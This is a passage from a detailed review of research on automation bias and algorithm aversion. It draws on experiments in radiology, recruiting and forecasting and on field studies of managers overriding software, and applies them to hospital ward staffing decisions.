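Wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 60 percentage points. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, that means 18 fewer correct ratings in every 100. If 2% are wrong and radiologists react in the same way, it means about one fewer. They might react differently, though, because a radiologist who sees an obviously wrong suggestion every few minutes has reason to start checking, while one who has seen none for a month may have stopped. The experiment could therefore overstate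 the total harm from a good tool and understate how likely radiologists are to accept any one of its errors.

The reported drop also compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of it reflects how much the right advice helped. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids this problem because nine readers interpreted the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as normal when working alone but only 23.3% when shown the false finding. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the harm to inexperienced readers is clear.

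Omission errors also occur in radiology. In a 2026 experiment, readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI and 39% when the AI had failed to mark them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the unmarked cancers less often and for less time, which suggests the missing mark affected where they searched as well as how they judged what they saw. The experiment had only ten readers, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that 28 of its 60 mammograms had an AI error, again far more than in normal work. A ward manager would make a similar error if a rota screen highlighted shortages on Thursday and Friday but missed one on Saturday, and she didn't check Saturday as a result.

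Experience seems to protect people from wrong recommendations when it lets them reach their own answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had one version with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, so differences in difficulty between cases could not explain the result. Among trainees in their first three years, the share of correct treatment recommendations fell from 77.3% with correct estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones. Among those in their last two years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

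The advanced trainees also recognised the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's figure was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the beginners. This is close to calibrated trust, but the wrong risk figures were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. It would be much harder to recognise the error in a recommendation of five nurses where six are needed, so experience may not protect a ward manager as well. Not every study finds that experience helps. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found that errors did not differ significantly with experience of AI or of reading mammograms.

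### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Choosing job applicants is closer to a supervisor's work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses an experiment on this task to test whether a better tool makes people careless. The paper begins with a mathematical model. In a simplified version, a recruiter can accept a recommendation that is right with probability *p*, or spend effort *C* to check it and always find the right answer. If a right answer is worth 1, accepting is worth *p* on average and checking is worth 1 − *C*, so she checks only if *p* is below 1 − *C*.

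If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter will check every recommendation from a tool that is right 85% of the time and so make no mistakes, but she will accept everything from a tool that is right 95% of the time and so be wrong in 5% of cases. The more accurate tool therefore leads to worse decisions, even though she is behaving sensibly given the effort that checking takes.

To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumes that checking always finds the right answer, and the result depends on this assumption. If checking found the right answer only 90% of the time, the recruiter would be right at most 90% of the time with the weaker tool and would do better with the stronger one. Ward managers cannot check a staffing forecast perfectly, so the model is not a general reason for hospitals to prefer worse software. It does explain why a manager might check less as the software improves.

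To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applicants for a software job, solely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either with no AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and those with a tool knew how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20 based on accuracy.

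Recruiters with the 85% tool followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% tool. They also made slightly worse decisions, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's regression results that recruiters decided correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one.

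Collins interprets these numbers differently. Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the better tool. They were right 74.4% of the time, so their interventions lowered their accuracy by more than ten points. Even if they accepted all of the tool's mistakes, they must also have rejected at least 12% of its correct recommendations. The recruiters spent less effort with the better tool, as the model predicts, but following it too much was clearly not their only problem.

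Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Besides giving the number, the instructions presented the 85% tool's record as "very good" in several ways, for example by saying that it had made "a few" mistakes where the other had made "some". This wording might have caused the effect, and the result on the confidence scale only just reached significance. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The paper was still unpublished when he wrote in December 2024.

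More experienced recruiters did better than the others with the weaker tool but worse with the better or perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their habit of thinking independently, which helps when the advice is often wrong and hurts when it is nearly always right. A senior ward manager might therefore catch more of the software's bad recommendations than a new colleague, but also reject more of its good ones. Her experience would improve her decisions overall only if catching the bad recommendations helped more than rejecting the good ones hurt.

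### Biased advice about job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. The researchers controlled for the quality of the CVs. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its bias, and when it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time.

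People without AI showed no racial preference overall, so the biased advice probably caused the difference. Yet each choice could look reasonable on its own, because a recommendation is a convenient way to decide between two applicants who seem equally good. Someone would have to count the choices to see the harm.

Staffing software can create the same problem when it recommends who should work as well as how many staff are needed. Suppose two nurses are equally suitable for Saturday night and the software keeps choosing the one who works part-time. The manager has no reason to reject any single rota, and she will see the unfairness only if she counts weekend shifts over several months. To test for this, a hospital would have to compare how weekend shifts are distributed with and without the software, because putting deliberate errors in individual rotas would not reveal it.

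People's decisions can be biased even when they don't generally defer to software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes automation bias from selective adherence, in which people follow an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes and discount it when it doesn't. A hospital would need to respond to the two differently, because a manager who accepts every recommendation needs a reason to check, while one who accepts only what she already believes about part-time staff is checking against the wrong standard. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people followed moderately biased recommendations whether the bias was towards white or non-white applicants. This fits deference better than a shared stereotype, although different people may have held different stereotypes.

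### Advice from colleagues and language models

Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A ward manager who accepts a wrong number from the software might also have accepted it from the hospital's planning office. If so, replacing the software with a planner would not solve the problem. Software could still do more damage, because one faulty rule can affect every ward on the same day.

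A trial of a language model shows why researchers need to know what people would have done without advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

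When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Automation bias can't account for all of this agreement, because physicians who could not see the suggestion gave the same diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because it was often a tempting one. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The trial was too small to show whether seeing a wrong suggestion made physicians more likely to agree with it, since its results are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of agreeing to odds five times as high. One of its authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

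In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The uncertain result of Cusacovich and colleagues should therefore not be taken as a sign that physicians can filter out such errors. Staffing software that explains its recommendations in fluent sentences may carry a similar risk, but these trials tested diagnosis and did not compare fluent advice with a number alone.

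### Which conditions a supervisor's shift shares

People tend to make more commission errors when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026). *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, describes a pathology experiment in which readers followed wrong suggestions on hard cases, although the tool improved their performance overall. Some staffing advice is also hard to check. A manager can compare a recommendation with the admissions list in a few minutes, but to check the forecast of sick leave she would need to make her own. People sometimes skip even easy checks, as happened with Skitka's students, who had only to look at a gauge.

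People are probably more likely to follow a wrong recommendation after a long run of good ones. Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when their tool was better, and Dratsch and colleagues built up their tool's credibility before introducing errors. Staffing software is likely to build credibility without anyone intending it, by being roughly right on ordinary weekdays for months before it errs on a holiday or during an outbreak. A general warning may not be enough to counter this. The imaging review reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

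Ward managers usually know their own ward well, which should help them as it helped the advanced trainees. But a site manager who covers six wards at night may not know that one ward's patients need two people to turn them, or that a nurse on another has never worked there before. On an unfamiliar ward she is more like the early-stage trainees, and is probably more likely to accept a wrong staffing number.

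The effect of a heavy workload is uncertain. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to having several tasks at once, and Skitka's students had to steer while they watched the gauges, but Skitka did not compare busy students with idle ones. The aid didn't improve their steering or make the session feel easier, so it apparently freed little attention for checking. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters an hour for 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each, and did not vary the time limit. Cusacovich and colleagues treated recent workload only as an exploratory question. These experiments therefore don't show how many more wrong recommendations a manager would approve on a shift with two nurses off sick than on a quiet one.

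Making a supervisor accountable for the rota is unlikely to be enough to stop her following wrong recommendations. The evidence from pilots is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Unlike the people in most experiments, a supervisor answers for her decisions, and she faces consequences that a simulator cannot reproduce, such as having to work the short shift herself. These consequences could make her more careful than the students or the recruiters were.

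## Experiments in which people discount good recommendations

Supervisors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. Researchers test for this with a forecasting model they know is more accurate than most people, and record who uses it. None of the experiments described here involved staffing. In most of them, students or online workers forecast things like exam results, airline traffic or the popularity of songs.

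### After people see a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same facts. In a practice round of 15 applicants, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the right answers, some saw how their own compared, and some saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

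The model was off by 22 percentiles on average and would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10. The participants did worse, with an average error of 27 percentiles and earnings of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

Across the paper's five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human forecaster's predictions saw the model do better in the practice round. In three of four comparisons, these people were still significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human forecaster's mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human forecasts.

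The pattern also appeared when participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The effect was not always large. In one of these experiments, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

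Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen the model's forecasts still expected about 15. A ward manager who expects the software to match demand exactly will be disappointed on most shifts, even if its forecasts are good.

### A small amount of control

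In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to get people to use an imperfect model. They told 288 people that a model's forecasts of students' results on a maths test were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. 32% of people chose to use the forecasts when they could not change them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

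People used the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% used the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Those who could adjust by 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average, and those who could adjust by 2 moved them by 1.3.

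The adjustments added little or no accuracy. In the second round of a third experiment, forecasts with limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the model's unchanged forecasts (18.2). Forecasts that people could adjust freely were off by 20.3, and forecasts made without the model were off by 24.5. People partly chose their own method, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap. But people were randomly offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

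The participants had the same information as the model, so they had little reason to make large changes. A ward manager may have a good reason to change the number, such as late surgery that will need two more nurses. If the hospital lets her change it by only one, the shift will be a nurse short. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that tight limits on changes may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

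### The same advice with two labels

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged guesses.

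In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people moved 45% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way towards advice they thought came from people. The results were similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% and 21%) and predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation". When 119 other researchers tried to predict the result for attraction, they expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

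People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, one group received a guess from one randomly chosen person, and another received an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the best weight is 50% for the single person's guess and over 99% for the average. Participants gave the person's guess 24% and the average 34%, so they underweighted both, but underweighted the average much more.

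A hospital could therefore find that its managers prefer the software to the planning office, and still have managers who underuse the software.

### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict less when the comparison is limited to people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. This includes Logg and colleagues' participants and the control groups in the 2015 experiments. Those control groups either preferred the model or had no clear preference. Supervisors may therefore initially trust a new staffing tool more than its developers expect, and lose that trust after the first visible shortage.

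A model's mistakes only partly explain why people reject its advice, because people also compare advice with their own judgment. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's results. They found that 88% of people chose the model's forecast over another participant's, while 66% chose it over their own. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people could use their own forecasts or take an adviser's unchanged. They were told that the adviser, either a model or a past participant, was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When the adviser was a model, 46% used its forecasts, compared with only 21% when it was a past participant. Many people who seem averse to algorithms may simply prefer their own judgment to anyone's advice.

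More recent evidence from Agarwal and Moehring (2025) supports this. People who checked facts with the help of AI predictions responded too little when the AI was confident, more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI. If supervisors are similar, showing them the software's record alone will help less than showing it next to their own. Even this may not be enough, since people who saw both records in 2015 still tended to discount the model, though most had seen it do better.

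Overconfidence can't fully explain why people reject the model either. In one of the 2015 experiments, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's rather than their own, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

Experts may discount advice more than other people do. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions and advice to 70 national security professionals, who often make forecasts at work, and to 301 online workers. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. This fits Dell'Acqua's finding that experienced recruiters did worse than others with the more accurate tools.

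The accuracy result depends on three forecasts, though. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and one did. Anyone who started with a higher estimate was right to ignore the advice. The two groups also differed in gender as well as expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men. The experiment is a reason to check whether senior ward managers dismiss good recommendations, but it doesn't show that they will.

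The subject of the forecast seems to matter less than one might expect, since people preferred the algorithm even for predicting romantic attraction. The form of the question may matter more. In the 2015 experiments, people had to choose one forecaster for every paid forecast. Someone who wanted to give the model 45% of the weight could not do so, and might choose herself instead. The same person would appear averse to algorithms in those experiments and appreciative of them in Logg and colleagues'. Staffing software that offers only "accept" and "reject" forces a similar choice, while a manager who can edit the number may settle somewhere in between.

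Incentives don't explain the conflict, because both groups of researchers rewarded accurate forecasts, but they do affect how often people choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues compared three ways of paying people who had seen both sets of forecasts. People chose the model less often when a forecast earned money for being within 20 percentiles of the truth than when it had to be within 5, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.059). The 20-percentile group also chose the model less often than people whose pay depended on their average error, and the evidence for that difference was stronger. The easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's. A manager who has to explain only serious shortages is in a similar position, and may feel that her own number is good enough.

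### When the work speeds up

When customers arrive faster than a worker can comfortably serve them, this may also affect how much she relies on advice. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this in a laboratory version of a customer service job. Participants made recommendations to customers over five rounds, and some had an algorithm to advise them.

*Algorithm Reliance* found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when the algorithm was better and when customers arrived faster. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better algorithm made better recommendations, and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations. Greater reliance on a busy shift therefore helps only if the tool is good.

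People who were willing to follow advice did not always decide faster. *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan summary of the research, reports that the roughly 400 participants were reluctant to use the algorithm to make quick decisions. A worker may read the recommendation, think the case through anyway and then accept it. Her record will show high reliance on the algorithm even though it saved her little time.

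A 2022 working paper by the same researchers, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, suggests why load matters. The effect of load grew over time because busy participants used the algorithm more often and received more feedback about it. More experience therefore led to more reliance, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments relied on the model less after seeing its results. This is possibly because people can notice when an algorithm helps them through a queue, while a forecast that misses by 22 percentiles mostly looks wrong. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to test this explanation.

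The result may not carry over well to staffing. A busy service worker makes more decisions and so learns faster how good the algorithm is, whereas a busy ward manager fills the same number of shifts with less time for each, and rarely finds out whether the recommendation was right. She may still rely on the software more when she is busy, as the accounts of Lee and See and of Parasuraman and Manzey also suggest, but she would lack the feedback that could justify doing so.

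### Private information and a fixed weight

In most of these experiments, participants who overrode the model had no information that it lacked, but supervisors often have some. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people use such information poorly because they average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they have valuable private information. The paper calls this naïve advice weighting.

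The habit leads people to rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable, according to *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025). Both errors make their predictions worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a ward manager always schedules the midpoint between her own number and the software's. On Monday the software correctly recommends 8 nurses. She has no special information, but she remembers a hard Monday last month and would choose 10, so she schedules 9, one too many. On Thursday the software again recommends 8, but she knows that late surgeries will create work for two more nurses. Her own number, 10, is right this time, but she again schedules 9, one too few.

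She gave the software a weight of 50% on both days, when the right weight was 100% on Monday and zero on Thursday. A researcher who saw only Monday would say that she was averse to the algorithm, and one who saw only Thursday would say that she deferred to it. Her two-day total of 18 nurses matched what the ward needed, so neither mistake would show up in the monthly staffing budget.

Telling her to trust the software more would not solve the problem. If she gives it a weight *w* on both days, she schedules 10 − 2*w* nurses each time. Monday then has 2 − 2*w* nurses too many and Thursday has 2*w* too few, so the two errors add up to 2 nurses whatever the weight. More trust reduces Monday's surplus and increases Thursday's shortage by the same amount, which makes the ward worse off if a shortage does more harm than a surplus.

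When private information is rare, accepting every recommendation produces less error than giving it a weight of 50%. Suppose four shifts in five are like Monday and one is like Thursday. With a weight of 50%, the manager is wrong by one nurse on each shift, or five in total. If she accepted every recommendation, she would be wrong only on the day of the late surgery, by two nurses. A hospital that compared these totals might decide to stop managers overriding the software. But a manager who accepted the recommendation on the first four shifts and added two nurses on the fifth would make no errors.

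To do that, she would have to stop averaging and adjust the software's number only for facts it lacks. This is hard because she has to know which facts the software uses.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a related mistake mathematically. In their model, a person has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. Whether the AI helps depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also covers correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping information as independent. For example, a manager who has read the same admissions list that the software used should learn little from their agreement, but she may treat it as a second opinion.

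### How often people know something useful

The value of an override depends on how often supervisors have information that the software lacks. Evidence from radiology suggests that such information can be valuable. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

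College advising is a little closer to a supervisor's work, because advisers know their students much as a ward manager knows her staff. Schechtman and colleagues analysed records from a trial at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of dropping out and five advisers decided how to help. They tested whether the advisers' actions were linked to students' later results in ways that data available to an algorithm could not explain. About two in three actions plausibly drew on information outside that data. The advisers' notes mentioned things like money problems and personal circumstances.

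Advisers who used expert judgment would pass the test, but passing does not prove that they chose well. The researchers also did not have the software's original risk scores. A ward manager's knowledge may be less useful for deciding how many nurses a shift needs than for deciding which nurses should work it.

Agarwal and Moehring propose dividing the work by case. In fact-checking, the best policy they found was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no further benefit. In staffing, this policy would work for ordinary Mondays but could fail on the Thursday with late surgery. If the software had no record of the surgery, nothing in its data would lower its confidence, so it would set the staffing number without input from the one person who knew about the surgery.

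## Records of managers' overrides in working businesses

When managers in working businesses reject good advice, they risk lost sales, wasted wages or a bad shift, whereas people in laboratory experiments risk only a small bonus. The managers' software can also record both what it recommended and what they did instead. Researchers have used such records mostly to study decisions about stock and prices, and only a few studies cover staffing.

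### Store managers who change the labour schedule

The field study closest to a supervisor's decision comes from a large grocery retailer that uses commercial software to forecast demand and schedule labour. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) analyses how managers' overrides of this software affect store performance. The 2024 version, in Harvard Business School's *Publications*, uses five years of administrative data from more than 500 stores to examine whether head office should let managers override the software.

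Kwon's dissertation describes the research as examining how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the tool, which suggests that at least some overrides help. The research was still a working paper in 2026, according to the reference list in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

Higher labour productivity, usually measured as output per hour worked, doesn't always mean better staffing. Suppose a store sells $20,000 of goods on a Saturday with 200 hours of labour, or $100 per hour. The manager cuts 20 hours from the recommended schedule, queues grow and sales fall to $18,900. Productivity rises to $105 per hour. But if the store makes a gross profit of 30 cents on each dollar of sales and pays $15 an hour, it has given up $330 in gross profit to save $300 in wages. On a hospital ward, a measure such as patients per nurse hour would rise whenever a nurse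 was absent, even though the ward was short-staffed.

An override can also affect later shifts. If inconsistent schedules increase lateness and absence, as Kwon argues, a manager who keeps rewriting the rota may see more of both the following week. A study that looked only at the overridden shifts would miss this effect, but timecards could show it. Harvard Business School also lists a study of lateness and absence by Kwon and Raman that covers 25.5 million timecards from more than 500 American grocery stores.

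Some overrides correct bad data. If the software schedules a cashier who left in March, the manager has to replace her, but an updated staff list would make that override unnecessary. If the record doesn't include reasons, this correction would look like a success for the manager's judgment. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* cites a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman on inaccurate inputs to labour scheduling software.

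UNC Kenan-Flagler's *optimizing work schedules humans vs machines* reports that when Belk, an American department store chain, let people override its automated schedules, they did so about half the time, and gross profit rose by 2% in a few months. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because seasonal demand or a sales promotion can have the same effect. Retailers also usually leave store wages out of gross profit, so adding staff can raise it even if the extra wages exceed what the extra sales bring in.

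### Why the raw comparison misleads

Managers choose which recommendations to override, and the shifts they change differ from the rest. This selection problem, as researchers call it, makes it hard to judge overrides by comparing those shifts with the ones on which managers followed the recommendation.

Suppose two store managers use the same tool. Its recommendations are off by an average of 1 worker on ordinary days and 4 on unusual days, such as the day of a local festival. Manager A overrides the tool only on unusual days, and manager B only on ordinary days.

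| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Days she overrides | Unusual | Ordinary |
| Average error when she follows the tool | 1 | 4 |
| Average error when she overrides it | 3 | 2 |
| Error the tool would have made on the overridden days | 4 | 1 |
| Average effect of an override | Error falls by 1 | Error rises by 1 |

Manager A's overrides reduce the error, and manager B's double it. But A's records show an error three times as large on days she overrides as on days she follows the recommendation, while B's show an error half as large. A company that looked only at this comparison would restrict A instead of B.

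Real managers can resemble either one. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on stock orders, store managers departed from the algorithm's recommendations most when it was most precise, and were more likely to follow them when it was least precise. The researchers call this a compliance trap and suggest that managers trust their own judgment when demand is easy to forecast and turn to the algorithm when it is hard. A raw comparison would make these managers look better than they are, as it does for manager B.

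Statistical adjustment solves only part of the problem. If the data include festivals, an analyst can compare festival days with each other. But the data usually lack the manager's private information, such as a surgeon's remark that the operating list will run long. The more she uses such information, the less her overridden shifts resemble other shifts.

Schechtman and colleagues prove a general version of this point in their study of college advisers. They show that observational data alone cannot establish that an expert directed help to the people who would benefit from it. Their own data came from a randomised trial, which assigned 1,037 students at Georgia State University either to specially trained advisers with early-warning software or to standard advising. The programme increased the graduation rate by 7% after six years, although Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions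 in the trial with significant benefits. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so it does not show how much the advisers' discretion contributed.

A hospital that gave rota software to half its wards would learn whether managers do better with the software than without it, but not whether they should be able to override it. To learn that, the hospital would have to vary what happens to the overrides.

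### A retailer that followed only some overrides

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment on overrides at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's tool forecast demand for each part in each store, using data such as product histories, local car registrations and the weather, and then recommended which parts to remove from the shelves. The merchants who chose the stores' stock rejected more than half of these recommendations.

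For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. If a merchant wanted to keep a water pump that the tool had marked for removal, for example, the first group of stores kept selling it and the second group stopped. Anything unusual about the pump was the same in both groups, so a difference in profit larger than chance would produce could be attributed to the override.

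In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report a trial covering more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the merchants' overrides were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the tool. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but their overrides increased profit by more than 23% on growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market.

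Overrides could reduce total profit despite the gain on growth-stage products because most of the parts were mature or declining. For example, if growth-stage products would have earned 10% of the profit had the retailer always followed the tool, a 23% gain on them would add 2.3% to the total. Overrides must then have reduced profit on everything else by about 9%. Under that assumption, allowing overrides only for growth-stage products would earn the retailer about 2.3% more than always following the tool, and about 9% more than always following its merchants.

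The merchants' advantage on new parts probably came from their contacts. A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from. But the original manufacturer learns early which parts need replacing, because owners take cars under warranty to dealers, who buy their parts from it. The merchants told the researchers that they often talked to people at such companies. A ward manager might have a similar advantage when a new clinic opens, if she has spoken to the doctors who will send patients there.

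The result for mature products doesn't transfer as easily to staffing. The merchants decided from head office what distant stores should stock, whereas a ward manager sees her ward every day. The merchants could also override the tool in only one direction, by keeping a part it recommended dropping, so the experiment provides little evidence about managers who cut a recommendation that is too high.

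### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In a later field experiment at an American car-parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers from *Management Science*, attributes the experiment to Kesavan and colleagues (2025) and reports that judgment helped most with products that had high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

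Both experiments found that people help most when the tool has little history to learn from. Their overall results may differ because people stepped in at different stages. Merchants overruled the tool's final decision in the earlier experiment, whereas in the later one they corrected its forecast and the algorithm still worked out what to stock.

A ward manager could do the same. Suppose she knows that six extra patients will arrive from surgery, and each needs 120 minutes of care during the late shift. If she enters them in the forecast, the software adds 720 minutes, or 1.5 nurses at 480 minutes each. If she can change only the final number, she might add three nurses, twice as many as the patients require, because she remembers how hard the last such evening was.

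The two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that changing a forecast is better than changing a final decision. But the later experiment shows that a company can lose money by removing people from the process altogether, even when its algorithm is good enough to run without them.

### When a company cannot randomise

Researchers rarely use natural experiments, in which something outside the manager's control changes the advice she sees or whether she can override it. Of the 39 papers in the special issue, eight used field experiments and only one used a natural experiment.

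Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Perdomo and others, cited by Schechtman and colleagues, used it to estimate how early-warning scores affected students in Wisconsin's public schools, and found small effects. The same method could be applied to rota software that highlights a shift when the predicted shortage reaches one nurse. Shifts with predicted shortages of 0.95 and 1.05 nurses are nearly identical, so any sudden difference between them would come from the highlighting. This would show only the effect of highlighting, however. To judge the managers' responses, a researcher would also need to know what they did next, and the Wisconsin study lacked that information about the schools.

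Changes to the software also give researchers a chance to study overrides. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines seven clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, where one manager per country sets the reduced prices. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended prices increased revenue by almost 6%. But when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations.

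Many of the Zara managers who overrode the software seemed to be following their old rule, which focused on how soon the stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the shops, for each additional week needed to sell the stock, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommended price, and their departures were 10.8% larger. The software already took the stock into account, so these managers probably had little private information to justify the overrides. A ward manager who falls back on last year's rota may be doing something similar.

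Zara then changed the screen in two steps. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was maximising, and later added a reference value so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an affected group's behaviour with the change in a comparison group's over the same period. The first step had no significant effect on how often managers followed the software. After both steps, franchise managers followed it 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%, but still overrode more than four in ten recommendations.

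Workload affected the two groups of managers differently. In shops that Zara owned, each additional price to set was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of departing from the recommendation and with departures that were 22.6% larger. Franchise managers tended weakly in the opposite direction, perhaps because they left the extra work to the software. Lee and See's account of trust would predict this difference if franchise managers trusted the software more, but it could have other causes. Hospital managers therefore won't necessarily follow rota software more often when they are busy.

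### Scoring both numbers against actual demand

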